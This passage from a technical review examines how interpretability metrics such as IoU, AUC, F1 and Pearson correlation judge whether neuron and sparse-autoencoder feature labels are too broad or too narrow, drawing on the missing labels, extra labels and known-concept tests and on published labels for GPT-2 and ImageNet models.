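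There is a strong argument that detection and fuzzing would fail the extra labels test. Balanced accuracy already fails it on whole datasets when concepts are rare, because false labels make up a tiny share of the inactive inputs. Choosing equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples doesn't help, since balanced accuracy already gives the two groups equal weight.

With a small sample, the score also tends to either change noticeably or not change at all. Suppose a concept is present in 0.1 per cent of passages, a feature matches it exactly, and a run uses 5 random non-activating examples. If false labels double the number of passages marked as containing the concept, the chance that any of the 5 has a false label is 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of runs, the score does not change. With 50 non-activating examples, the chance is still only 4.9 per cent. Replacing balanced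 accuracy with F1 would not change these chances.

Fuzzing may be even less likely than detection to reveal that a label is too broad. In the earlier example, the feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", but its label mentions only "Tom". A detection run can reveal the error if one of the non-activating passages contains "Tom" without "Hello". A fuzzing run also needs one of the marks to fall on that "Tom".

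Missing labels should be easier to notice. If half of the activating examples lose their labels, agreement on that group drops from 100 to 50 per cent and balanced accuracy drops to 0.75. They are harder to notice if all the activating examples come from the feature's strongest activations, because a label that fits the strong activations but not the weaker ones will still score well.

Neither study tested this argument directly. Oikarinen and colleagues tested balanced accuracy on whole datasets and top-and-random sampling with correlations, but not detection or fuzzing. Chen did not add or delete labels. The argument also assumes that the non-activating examples are random. A pipeline that deliberately picks non-activating passages that fit the label could detect broad labels much more often. Running the extra labels test on an existing detection pipeline, first with random non-activating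 examples and then with deliberately chosen ones, would show whether the argument holds and whether it depends on random selection.

Tian and colleagues found that some features with high automated scores often fail to activate on new texts similar to the examples that activate them, which is at least consistent with the argument.

### Generated images leave real examples unlabelled

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images for each label, so it does not need labelled images. For a label such as "submarine", a text-to-image model produces 50 images from a prompt like "realistic photo of a close up of submarine". *CoSy* then compares the unit's activations on these images with its activations on a control set of natural images, usually the validation images from the dataset used to train the network.

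CoSy uses two scores, AUC and mean activation difference (MAD). AUC here is the chance that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than a control image does. It treats the concept as the ground truth, so it corresponds to inverse AUC in the tables above. CoSy divides MAD by the standard deviation of the control activations.

CoSy labels every control image as lacking the concept, but some of them contain it. For example, the ImageNet validation set has 50 images of each class, so if CoSy generates 50 submarine images, its concept vector labels those as submarines but not the 50 real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this vector therefore already resembles the one the missing labels test creates by removing labels.

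Metrics that pass the missing labels test would give correct labels lower scores when control images contain the concept but are counted as lacking it. A unit that responds perfectly to submarines is active on all 100 submarine images, but 50 of them count as false negatives, so its IoU is 0.5. The score is much lower for common concepts. If dogs appear in 5,000 of 50,000 control images, a perfect dog detector has an IoU of 50/5,050, or about 0.01. The score would depend mostly on how common the concept is in the control set.

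CoSy needs metrics that tolerate unlabelled examples, and an experiment shows that its two metrics do. Kopf and colleagues scored the correct labels of 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks, once with the full control set and once without the real images of each neuron's class.

| Network | AUC, real images kept | AUC, removed | MAD, kept | MAD, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6.46 | 6.59 |
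| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.11 | 7.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.74 | 8.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 13.12 | 14.70 |

Keeping the real images in the control set leaves AUC unchanged to two decimal places. This is expected from the formula, because they make up only 0.1 per cent of the set and would lower AUC by only about 0.0005 even if they activated the neuron as strongly as the generated images. MAD is 2 to 11 per cent lower when they are kept, partly because a few strong activations increase the standard deviation by which CoSy divides.

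Kopf and colleagues present this stability as evidence that their method is reliable. It is an advantage for CoSy's purpose, but it also makes inverse AUC and MAD fail the missing labels test. Some active images lack a label because nobody labelled them, and others because the label is too narrow. These cases look the same in the concept vector, so a metric cannot ignore the first kind and still penalise the second.

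Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, and dogs appear in 10 per cent of the control images. Generated images of dogs activate the unit more strongly than the other 90 per cent of control images, and more strongly than the real dogs about half the time, so the label "dog" has an AUC of about 0.95. Generated images of poodles activate it just as strongly, so the label "poodle" also has an AUC of about 0.95, even though it excludes most of the dogs that activate the unit.

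CoSy is much better at detecting labels that are too broad than labels that are too narrow. With the label "animal", many of the generated images would show cats, birds or fish, which do not activate the unit, so the score would fall. Top-and-random sampling is worse at detecting labels that are too broad, because it tests a label thoroughly on inputs that activate the unit but rarely includes inputs that fit the label and leave the unit inactive. Huang and colleagues avoided CoSy's weakness with narrow labels by using generated sentences only to measure precision and real text to measure recall.

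Kopf and colleagues also checked that wrong labels score badly. Randomly chosen labels had an average AUC of 0.44 to 0.49, against 0.98 or 0.99 for correct ones. This shows that the metric doesn't accept every label, but a random ImageNet class is usually nothing like the right one, so the check rarely covers the harder case of a partly right label such as "poodle".

The same limitation applies to the comparison of labelling methods on hidden units. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, a method that chooses labels by AUC, had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96 across six networks. MILAN, the method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. Unlabelled control images cannot explain MILAN's low scores. Some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to turn into pictures, and the generated images often activated the units no more than control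 images did. The high scores of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT show that their labels name something the units respond to, but the labels could still omit most of what activates the units.

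## Whether the tests track real labelling errors, and what a pass leaves unchecked

The missing labels and extra labels tests change a concept's labels at random, but real mistakes in labelling neurons are not random. A method that mislabels a beagle neuron is more likely to produce "hound" or "dog" than "beagle" plus an arbitrary set of other pictures. A metric might therefore detect random changes and still miss the mistakes that labelling methods make.

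### Related concepts instead of random damage

The objection does not apply to an ideal neuron. Its four counts depend only on how many labels are missing or extra, not on which inputs they belong to. If a neuron is active on all dogs and nothing else, IoU is 0.5 for any label that covers half of the dogs, whether that half is chosen at random or is made up of the larger breeds.

On a real unit, the choice of inputs matters. Suppose we add a group of labels, of which $h$ land on active inputs and $m$ on inactive ones. A little algebra shows that IoU rises exactly when

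$$\frac{h}{m} > IoU.$$

If we instead remove a group containing $t$ true positives and $f$ false positives, IoU rises exactly when

$$\frac{t}{f} < IoU.$$

Under random deletion, $t/f$ equals $TP/FP$ on average, which is always higher than IoU, so the score falls. Switching to a related concept does not always lower the score. Suppose a superclass has 100 images, and the 20 images that count as active all come from one subclass of 60 images. IoU is 20/100, or 0.20, for the superclass label and 20/60, or 0.33, for the subclass label, so the label that is too specific scores higher.

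Oikarinen and colleagues checked how often this happens by repeating both tests on the output neurons of ViT-B/16. They used real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. In the extra labels test, they gave each of the 1,000 single-class neurons the labels of the smallest superclass containing its class. In the missing labels test, they gave each of about 400 superclass neurons the labels of its largest subclass. The table gives the decrease accuracy in per cent.

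| Metric | Missing: random | Missing: WordNet | Extra: random | Extra: WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| AUPRC | 99.2 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| F1 | 97.4 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| IoU | 96.8 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Recall | 96.3 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 44.2 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
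| Accuracy | 44.7 | 31.3 | 46.1 | 71.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 64.5 |
| AUC | 99.2 | 97.1 | 17.5 | 52.1 |
| Pearson correlation (T&R) | 100.0 | 99.2 | 47.5 | 70.1 |
| Spearman correlation | 70.5 | 75.3 | 37.4 | 20.6 |

Oikarinen and colleagues call the two sets of results "essentially identical". The verdicts are the same, since none of the 18 metrics crosses the 90 per cent line in either test, but some of the values differ substantially. In the extra labels test, balanced accuracy rises from 0 to 64.5 per cent and AUC from 17.5 to 52.1 per cent.

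The likely reason is the amount of damage rather than the kind. Random damage doubles the number of labels, but a WordNet superclass can add more because it can contain many classes. When Oikarinen and colleagues tripled the labels at random in an earlier experiment, balanced accuracy fell on 63.6 per cent of units, close to the WordNet figure. Balanced accuracy can therefore detect labels that are far too broad, but not those that are only slightly too broad.

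IoU and F1 do somewhat worse with real subclasses than with random deletions. If the researchers set aside the usual 5 per cent of neurons for tuning, the percentages imply that IoU did not fall on 32 of 380 superclass neurons, compared with 12 under random deletion. Some of these may be cases like the one with 20 active images, where a strict threshold leaves only the subclass that activates the unit most strongly. Pearson correlation, which uses no threshold, fell every time.

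This experiment is probably easier than most real comparisons. An output neuron is trained to separate its class from similar ones, so a beagle neuron should barely activate on other hounds. A hidden neuron has no such training target and may respond to several related classes, which raises $h/m$ and makes a broader label harder to reject. In some of these cases, the broader label is the better description.

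### Which labelling errors the tests represent

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real errors make a label either too specific or too generic. The first three rows below are the common cases they discuss. The other rows are harder to fit into either category.

| Error | Example | Corresponding test |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to several concepts and the label names one | Active on cats and cars, labelled "cat" | Missing labels |
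| The unit responds to a concept only in some contexts | Active on flying birds, labelled "bird" | Extra labels |
| The top inputs share a concept by coincidence | Active on birds, labelled "sky" | Extra labels, if all active inputs show sky |
| The label covers some active inputs and many inactive ones | Active on "themselves" but not "herself", and on text without such pronouns, labelled "reflexive pronouns" | Both in part |
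| The label has nothing to do with the unit | Active on dogs, labelled "bridge" | Neither |
| The unit has no coherent pattern | Active on unrelated words | Neither |

Errors of the first two kinds are easy to find in language models. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt", which is too generic. Another feature's label describes its main concept, but the feature also responds strongly to other concepts.

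A coincidence can produce a label that is too generic and also leaves out active inputs. For example, if the bird unit's strongest images all show sky but the unit also responds to caged birds indoors, the label "sky" adds inactive inputs and misses active ones. The pronoun example from Huang and colleagues also has both faults. The tests introduce only one fault at a time, so they do not show how a metric should weigh one against the other.

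Two metrics that pass the tests can weight missing and extra concept labels differently. Suppose one label has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.40, and another has 0.60 for both. F1 is 0.56 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. For binary activations and rare concepts, Pearson correlation is close to the square root of recall times precision, which is 0.62 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so it ranks the first higher.

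Graded activations make the case of several concepts less simple too. Suppose cats and cars are equally rare, and a unit has an activation of 1 on cats, $w$ on cars and 0 on everything else. Pearson correlation is close to $1/\sqrt{1+w^2}$ for the label "cat" and $(1+w)/\sqrt{2(1+w^2)}$ for "cat or car". The fuller label scores higher only if

$$w > \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41.$$

Including a second concept in a label therefore lowers the correlation if that concept activates the unit less than 41 per cent as strongly as the first. The missing labels test does not detect this effect, because random deletion removes cats and cars in equal proportion.

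*DECODE* sorts the failures of automatic labelling into four kinds, which correspond only partly to the two tests. In "missed context", the label omits a shared topic, domain or tone, which usually makes it too generic. In "missed syntax", it omits a surface pattern, such as a common prefix. If a feature activates on words beginning with "sta" and the label names a meaning that only a few of those words share, the label can both exclude words that activate the feature and include words that don't.

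The other two kinds are faults of the autoencoder rather than the label. "Noisy activation" means a feature has no coherent pattern, so there is no correct concept vector to damage. "Incoherent splitting" means two features divide one concept without a meaningful boundary, such as when each activates on an arbitrary set of mathematical terms. The label "mathematics" then resembles the output of the extra labels test, because about half the inputs with that label don't activate the feature, for no describable reason. A good metric should give the label a low score, but there may be no better short label.

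Neither test covers the most obvious error, a wholly unrelated label. Consider a contrived metric that divides the smaller of $|a|$ and $|c|$ by the larger, where $|a|$ is the number of active inputs and $|c|$ is the number with the concept. On an ideal neuron, the score starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 in both tests, at every frequency, exactly as IoU does. But the score doesn't depend on whether the neuron is active on the same inputs that contain the concept, so a dog neuron would score 1 with the label "bridge" if bridges were as common as dogs.

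### Units whose correct label is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a *known-concept test*, which compares correct labels with many wrong ones, most of them unrelated. It works as follows.

1. Take a set of units whose correct labels are known, and a list of candidate labels that includes all of them.
2. Score every unit against every label. With 1,000 units and 1,000 labels, this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct.
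3. Rank all the pairs together by score.
4. Measure how well the correct pairs come out on top, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The result is 1 if every correct pair outranks every wrong one, and about 0.001 for random scores in this example.

AUPRC is one of the metrics under test, and it also measures how well each metric ranks the pairs.

The test has ten settings. Four use the ImageNet outputs of ViT-B/16, with or without superclasses, and take labels from either the dataset or SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. Two use Places365 outputs, one with each source of labels. The other four are the two CUB200 settings and the two GPT-2 models.

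The table gives the average over all ten settings and the results for three of the ImageNet settings.

| Metric | Average | Classes only | With superclasses | With superclasses, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.699 |
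| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.809 | 0.999 | 0.861 | 0.647 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.643 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 | 0.616 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.127 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.669 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.576 |
| Pearson correlation (T&R) | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.491 |
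| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The five metrics that pass the label tests have the highest averages. Pearson correlation is first or second in nine of the ten settings and third in the other. AUPRC scores higher than Pearson correlation in all three settings where SigLIP supplied the labels for ImageNet or Places365, so the best metric may depend on where the concept vector comes from.

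When the test uses only ImageNet classes, it hardly separates the metrics. Wrong labels, such as "teapot" for a beagle neuron, are so far off that even recall scores 0.999. When Oikarinen and colleagues added the superclass units and labels, recall's score fell to 0.083. Every image of a beagle is also an image of a hound, a dog and an animal, so each of those labels has at least as high a recall as "beagle". If eleven wrong labels tied with each correct one, the score would be 1/12, or 0.083.

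This change confirms the extra-labels test on labels a real method might produce. A badly biased metric can look almost perfect in a comparison where nearly every wrong label is unrelated.

Otherwise, the two kinds of test agree only loosely. Precision fails the missing labels test but averages only 0.01 less than IoU on known concepts. Inverse AUPRC does well on the missing and extra labels tests but poorly on known concepts. On the same ImageNet units, including superclasses, its score fell for all units in the missing labels test and 99.6 per cent in the extra labels test, but its known-concept result is 0.113.

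This may be partly because inverse AUPRC favours common concepts. Even a unit with random activations scores about the concept's frequency, so a label present in 40 per cent of images scores about 0.4 by chance. The label tests compare two versions of a label on one unit, whereas the known-concept test ranks unit-label pairs from all units together. A metric can put the right label first for each unit and still do badly on the known-concept test if some units get higher scores than others for every label. That is a serious fault for anyone who keeps all labels above a fixed score, but not for someone who only wants the best label for one unit.

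### Cosine similarity depends on the average activation

Cosine similarity passes both label tests and comes second in the known-concept test, but it did much worse when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the CUB200 concept neurons and repeated the known-concept test. Its score dropped from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while the scores of all the other metrics did not change. These figures are from the paper's table. The paper's text gives a drop from 99.07 to 0.93 per cent, but the table agrees with the paper's main results for the same neurons.

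Adding a constant to a neuron's activations leaves their pattern unchanged. In a hidden layer, the constant also doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its biases. Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each vector before comparing them, so the constant has no effect on the score. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average, so the constant makes it start to favour labels that apply to nearly everything.

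If an ideal neuron's concept is present in 5 per cent of inputs, adding 1 to every activation makes its activation 2 on those inputs and 1 on the rest. Its cosine similarity is then 0.42 with the correct label and 0.98 with a label present in every input. Even an unrelated concept scores higher than the correct one if it appears in more than about 18 per cent of inputs.

The extra labels test would have revealed this weakness on a different set of units. Let the activation be $b$ when the concept is absent and $b+1$ when it is present. Doubling the labels multiplies the cosine similarity by

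$$\frac{2b+1}{\sqrt{2}\,(b+1)}.$$

For $b=0$ this is 0.707, the fall calculated earlier for an ideal neuron. For $b=1$ it is 1.06, so the score rises and the metric fails. The score rises whenever $b$ is above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Oikarinen and colleagues applied a softmax or sigmoid to the output activations, which brings most of them close to zero, so the problem did not appear in their tests. A pass is therefore evidence only about units like those tested, and cosine similarity should not be trusted on units with a high resting activation.

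### Limits that no choice of metric removes

The known-concept test needs units with known labels, and its results may not carry over to hidden neurons. This doubt, raised earlier, applies to all ten settings. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on the ranking. They are more confident in the label tests, because rare concepts cause most of the failures in those tests, whatever the type of unit.

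Every metric also takes the two vectors as given. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model in which a neuron appears to detect lung opacity but really responds to the markings of a particular hospital. If nearly all the images of lung opacity in the probing dataset came from that hospital, and the dataset included few other images from that hospital, the two concepts would have nearly the same concept vector. Pearson correlation, IoU and every other metric would then give both labels nearly the same score, and telling the labels apart would require different images.

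Sampling error affects metrics other than IoU, even those that are sensitive to wrong labels. For one concept present in 0.1 per cent of 50,000 images, the limit Yan and colleagues derived at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.006 for accuracy and 0.19 for inverse AUC. Accuracy also settled fastest in their simulations. It is stable for rare concepts partly because it barely responds to anything.

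When a language model predicts the activations, the concept vector may not depend on the label. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from stored text snippets. The same architecture, trained without labels as input, reached 83 per cent of the first model's score on held-out snippets. Chen therefore counts a score as evidence for a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label, and if shuffling the labels removes that advantage. Neither label test checks whether the concept vector depends on the label, because both start from a vector that the researchers know to be right.

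An accurate label may also fit many units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with another feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some of these labels are too generic. The annotators noted that certain "plural nouns" features respond only to algebra or scientific text, and a metric that passes the extra labels test should penalise a label that omits this restriction. But two features in different layers can both respond to all plural nouns, and then the same label is correct for both. A label can therefore score highly because it describes a feature accurately, even if it doesn't distinguish that feature from others.

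McCann proposes a separate score for that purpose. A language model compares texts that activate one feature but not a similar one with texts that do the reverse, and judges which fit the label better. A label that describes both features equally well should score about 0.5, however accurately it predicts either one. McCann has not yet tested the score on automatically written labels.

Finally, a pass does not check the causal claims that the first section set aside. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes two such claims about a feature that predicts the sentiment of a text. One is that changing the feature can steer the sentiment of the output, and the other, which needs a different test, is that the model uses the feature to judge sentiment.

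Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses neurons as their labels suggest. In one example, the model completes "The year after 2000 is" and the researchers record a neuron's activation. They then set the neuron to that value while the model completes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect, so they changed groups of neurons. On most tasks, groups chosen by the scores of their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random groups. The only exception was labels about numbers. Groups chosen because their activations matched the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best-matching 20 per cent of neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. A close match between activations and a concept can help to find neurons that matter,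 but it does not establish what any one of them does.

Puri and colleagues measure steering separately from the fit between label and activations. They multiply a neuron's activation by several factors, or set an autoencoder feature to several multiples of its maximum, and have a language model judge how often the concept appears in the resulting text. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs with the concept when the unit is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, the score is

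$$\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 10 per cent of outputs with the unit set to zero and in 40 per cent at the best setting, the score is 0.33. The Pearson correlation between activations and concept labels could be 1 for the same unit, or for a unit that has no effect on the output.

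## What the results mean for published neuron labels

A neuron label can be correct even if the metric supporting it fails the missing labels test or the extra labels test. But a high score on that metric is no evidence against one kind of error. If a neuron has a recall of 0.95 for both "dog" and "animal", recall gives no reason to prefer one label over the other. It would still count against "bridge", whose recall would be close to 0.

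A low score still counts against a neuron label, even when the metric fails the test. For example, a recall of 0.2 means that four in five inputs that activate the neuron lack the concept, and F1 then cannot exceed 0.33 even with perfect precision.

### Which scores support which labels

Researchers often choose a label with one metric and judge it with another. Bau and colleagues, for example, chose each label by IoU and then asked raters whether it fitted the unit's strongest inputs. The ratings alone don't protect against labels that are too generic, but choosing by IoU gives some protection, because a narrower candidate with a higher IoU would have been chosen instead.

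The table below uses Oikarinen and colleagues' classification of metrics and adds how each label was chosen. It includes the GPT-2 XL labels from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) and the INVERT labels from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023). MAIA is a vision-language model that runs its own experiments on a unit. Compositional explanations join several concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Sparse probes are linear probes that use only a few neurons.

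| Labels | How the label was chosen | Score reported | Error a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Raters named the theme of the top 60 images | Share of those images that fit (recall) | Too generic |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | Highest SoftWPMI, a variant of WPMI | Ratings of the top 10 images | Too generic |
| Bau and colleagues | Highest IoU | IoU, and ratings of 15 top image patches | Neither for IoU, too generic for the ratings |
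| Compositional explanations | Highest IoU | IoU | Neither, but scores are often low |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 read top passages | Top-and-random Pearson correlation | Too generic |
| Anthropic's autoencoder features | A language model read activating text | Top-and-random Spearman correlation | Too generic, sometimes too specific |
| Bykov and colleagues | Highest inverse AUC | Inverse AUC | Too specific |
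| MAIA | The model's own experiments | Activation difference on generated images | Too specific |
| Sparse probes | Researchers fixed the concept, then trained the unit | F1 | Neither, if the inputs are representative |

### Ratings of the strongest inputs

Suppose a dataset has a million images, of which 400,000 (40 per cent) show animals, and a unit activates on 1,000 of those animal images (0.1 per cent of the dataset) and no others. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1,000/400,000, or 0.0025. That is the highest precision possible for a unit that activates on so few images, because at most 1,000 of the animal images can activate it. The next table gives other scores for the same label, assuming that the unit is either on or off.

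| Score for "animal" | Value |
|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 |
| F1 on equal numbers of active and inactive images | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation, half active and half random images | 0.65 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation on all images | 0.04 |
| F1 on all images | 0.005 |
| IoU on all images | 0.0025 |

A rater who sees ten dogs may still object that the label "animal" is too generic, and the *CLIP-Dissect* guidelines told raters to answer "maybe" in such cases. But if the unit responds to animals of all kinds only when they are behind bars, a rater may not notice that the bars matter unless they also see animals that don't activate the unit.

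Zhou and colleagues counted a label as good if at least about three quarters of the 60 images fitted it, and around 60 per cent of units in each layer met this standard. The raters wrote the labels after looking at the same 60 images, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. For the objects they found in one late layer, the researchers also reported IoU and average precision on fully annotated scenes, which gives those labels much better support than the ratings alone would.

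Bau and colleagues asked raters whether a phrase described most of 15 image patches, so a label that matched only 8 could be accepted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by people. These percentages cover only the 194 of 256 units for which raters had already agreed with a human label.

In *CLIP-Dissect*, two evaluators scored the labels of 500 neurons, giving an average of 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also reports results beyond the top ten images for some of its most interpretable neurons. Their labels matched images from the top 0.1 per cent of activations quite well, but many images from the top 1 and 5 per cent showed concepts only slightly related to the label. The recall of even these labels therefore depends on the activation threshold.

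The same ratings determined which neurons the paper calls interpretable. The paper set a cut-off on SoftWPMI so that the labels above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. About 70 per cent of neurons in one network and 78 per cent in another exceeded the cut-off. Those percentages estimate how many labels fit the strongest images, but they give little information about how many labels are too generic.

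Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that used a metric that passed the tests. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) addresses this gap by having crowdworkers rescore several labelling methods.

### Correlation on selected passages

OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 wrote each label from the 20 text examples, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most strongly. Scoring on random text alone was difficult because neurons rarely activate, so the scores also use the passages that most strongly activate each neuron.

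In its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI says that the labels that scored at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". That fairly describes what the score measures, but it is a weaker claim than saying the label fits the neuron's behaviour in general. In their contributions list, Bills and colleagues credit a team member with first noticing that the explanations were "overly broad", which is the error that top-and-random sampling tends to miss. Huang and colleagues later found such errors in their audit, even among the best-scoring labels.

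Most of the labels are in doubt even without such an audit. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and even the larger count of about 1,700 is less than 1 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's automated scores use Spearman correlation on a similar sample, a method that fails both the missing-label and extra-label tests. For the features that Templeton and colleagues studied individually, their separate checks are better evidence than these scores. For example, those checks showed that the "typos in code" feature also responds to other bugs.

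### AUC and activation differences

Choosing the concept, or combination of concepts, with the highest inverse AUC often produces accurate labels that cover few images. Bykov and colleagues recognised this and let users set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one neuron of ResNet-18, three settings of this minimum gave three different labels. The last column is calculated from the AUC, which determines how many images without the concept, on average, activate the neuron more strongly than an image with it.

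| Label | Inverse AUC | Images with the concept | Other images ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.960 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.923 | 350 | 3,800 |
| Public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 0.823 | 800 | 8,700 |

The narrowest label has the highest AUC, yet the average image that fits it still ranks below about 2,000 images that do not. That is 13 times the number of images with the concept. For the two broader labels the ratio is about 11, so the lower AUC is weak evidence that they describe the neuron less well. (A few very low-ranked images can raise these averages a lot, so the top of each ranking may be cleaner than they suggest.)

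Bykov and colleagues also test whether each AUC differs significantly from chance. This helps reject meaningless labels, but the test is easy to pass. With 800 images of the concept among 50,000, an AUC of about 0.52 would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19 to 20 per cent for Network Dissection. Network Dissection was designed for units that produce a map of activations, which classifier outputs do not, so this gap does not show that AUC is a better metric than IoU. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, the methods tied in one case, and INVERT scored 99 per cent to Network Dissection's 95 per cent in the other.

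*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes how MAIA can look up the images that activate a unit most strongly and repeatedly test its own hypotheses. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA, giving it 25 rounds to generate images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. These experiments can reveal whether a label is too generic or too specific. If the unit stops responding when the snow is removed from a picture of a dog, "dog" is too generic. But the published score only compares activations on generated images, so a reader who wants evidence that a label is not too specific has to look at the experiments themselves.

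### A passing metric can still show a poor fit

The IoU of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required of a detector is low. When the active area and the concept are equally large, recall and precision at this IoU are both 0.077, so 92 per cent of the active area lies outside the concept. Some of this mismatch may arise because the method enlarges a coarse activation map to the size of the image, and because its fixed activation threshold limits the IoU of common concepts. We cannot tell from the score alone how much of the mismatch has these causes.

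The IoU also covers only images annotated for the label's category. For a texture label such as "striped", it excludes the unit's activity on images without texture annotations.

Some conclusions do not need accurate individual labels. When the researchers randomly rotated a layer's units, which preserves all the information in the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. That comparison can hold even if many labels are imprecise, because the same cut-off applies to the original and rotated units.

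Low IoU is a particular problem for compositional explanations. When IoU is only 0.05, a search can raise it by adding an "or" term that covers just over one new active input for every 20 new inactive ones. Long labels can therefore contain terms that hardly describe the unit, so it makes sense to check each term separately. The default version of clustered compositional explanations uses 15 concepts, three for each of five activation ranges, according to *Beyond Top Activations*.

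The choice of inputs complicates F1. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) calls an autoencoder feature interpretable if its label's F1 exceeds a cut-off on equal numbers of active and inactive examples. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) computes F1 on held-out active examples and random inactive ones, and calls the result a lightweight proxy.

Equal groups make precision look much higher than it is for a rare unit. On such a sample, "animal" had an F1 of 0.83 in the earlier example. A label present in only 1 per cent of images, again including all the active ones, would have an F1 of 0.996, although nine in ten of the images it covers leave the unit inactive. Its F1 on the full dataset would be 0.18. If a paper reports recall $R$, the share $q$ of inactive examples that fit the label, and the share $\alpha$ of all inputs that activate the unit, a reader can recover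 the precision on ordinary data:

$$P = \frac{\alpha R}{\alpha R + (1-\alpha)q}.$$

For "animal", $\alpha$ is 0.001, $R$ is 1 and $q$ is about 0.4, which gives 0.0025 again. For rarer concepts, a small sample may contain no inactive example that fits the label, in which case the formula gives a precision of 1 only because the sample was too small.

Finally, the highest-scoring label for a unit may still be poor, because some label always comes first, even for a unit with no describable pattern. The same problem arises when researchers start from a concept and search for the unit that best matches it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches autoencoder features to human annotations by F1 and finds that larger autoencoders get better matches simply because they have more features to choose from. It therefore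 subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Such a baseline matters most for common concepts, because a unit that is active on every image has an F1 of 0.57 for any concept present in 40 per cent of images.

### AUC and correlation for the same labels

Recent papers sometimes report a metric that fails the tests alongside one that passes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method meant to fix labels that name the wrong one of two things that often appear together, such as a spider and its web.

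1. Take the 30 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Pair each one with the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, that activates the unit less than its average.
3. Subtract from the strong image's CLIP vector $\phi^+$ some of what it shares with its partner's vector $\phi^-$. The result is $\phi^+ - \gamma\langle\phi^+,\phi^-\rangle\phi^-$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.
4. Add up the results, weighted by activation, and choose the label whose CLIP text vector aligns best with the total.

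Other methods labelled one autoencoder feature "spider" or "garden spider", while this one labelled it "spider web". Images generated from that label activated the feature much more strongly. The subtraction can also remove too much. An elephant feature was labelled "elephant tree" because its partner images showed other animals in the same habitat and the method removed what they had in common. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 instead of 1 gave "African elephant".

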